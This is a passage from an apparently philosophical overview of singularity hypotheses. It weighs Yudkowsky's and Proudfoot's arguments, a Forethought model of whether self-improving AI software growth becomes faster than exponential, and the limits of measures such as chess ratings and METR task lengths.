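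Yudkowsky replied that their model does not fit the history of intelligence. Natural selection, under roughly constant pressure, took far less time to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, to humans than from the first brains to *Australopithecus*. He thought that only a sudden reversal of this trend just above the human level could prevent an explosion. He also objected that the model leaves out feedback, since a self-improving AI does the improving itself. This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence always gets harder to increase. But he also said that roughly constant inputs have produced increasing outputs in technology, which does not fit Moore's law, because it needed ever more research.

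### Science or faith?

In *Software Immortals*, Proudfoot (2012) uses the name "techno-supernaturalism" for the belief that technology will soon give us immortality, bliss and even resurrection as software. Kurzweil wrote that the Singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly, and Proudfoot points out that St Anselm said much the same about God. Her more serious objection is the philosophical one that, even if computers improve as fast as Kurzweil predicts, people can survive as software only if a person is a pattern of information, and no trend in computing can show that. Moravec argues that to a simulated person the simulation is reality, but this assumes that somebody is there to experience it.

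Proudfoot reports that Kurzweil and others who share his hopes reply that they rely on scientific evidence, not faith. They do have evidence about computing, but it does not help answer her question about survival. That question, however, casts doubt only on the promise of immortality. An uploaded brain could still be superintelligent and change history even if it were not the person it copied, and Good's intelligence explosion does not involve an afterlife. So the charge of being religious, which Eden and colleagues also attribute to Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Bello, fits some singularity hypotheses much better than others. Whether the rest are scientific depends on what evidence could count for or against them.

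### What measurements of AI can show

Recent models of self-improving AI already account for ideas getting harder to find. In one from Forethought, the efficiency of AI software, A, grows at a speed proportional to L^λ × A^(1 − β), where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 because ideas get harder to find. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, L rises in proportion to A, and the speed becomes proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). Growth is then faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β. If λ = 0.7, the exponent is 1.3 when β = 0.4, but 0.8 when β = 0.9, which makes growth slower than exponential. Thorstad is right that research gets harder, but whether this prevents an explosion depends on how much harder it gets.

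In this model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a finite date. Forethought argues that this is misleading, because each round of improvement takes time. Suppose that the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years. But if no round can take less than a month, at most 48 fit into those four years, and A stays finite. A can still grow extremely fast without reaching infinity. If it grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, it will be about three hundred times as large after a year. Forethought thinks it plausible that growth will settle into a rapid exponential once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and then level off. That would be an S-curve, like those Modis describes, but its ceiling might be many orders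 of magnitude above the starting point.

The growth is also hard to measure. Chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds against a fixed opponent improve exponentially. The linear gains in chess and Go that Thorstad cites are therefore partly a result of the scale. METR, which evaluates AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, and Forethought reported in August 2026 that these lengths had been growing exponentially or perhaps faster. But the tasks are routine professional work on a computer. An AI with an infinite score could do such work with perfect reliability for any length of time and still learn inefficiently or lack creativity.

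By 2026, AI systems were also helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them, so part of the feedback Good imagined already exists. Forethought treats increasing returns over some period as limited evidence of an explosion, but argues that no finite stretch of data can confirm or rule one out, because growth may later speed up or slow down. It recommends also tracking how long each round of improvement takes.

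Even with a reliable measure of acceleration, we could not tell whether a discontinuity was coming, because a turning point in history does not require progress to follow any particular curve. Forethought points out that if AI merely made AI research ten times as fast, each year would bring progress that would otherwise have taken a decade.
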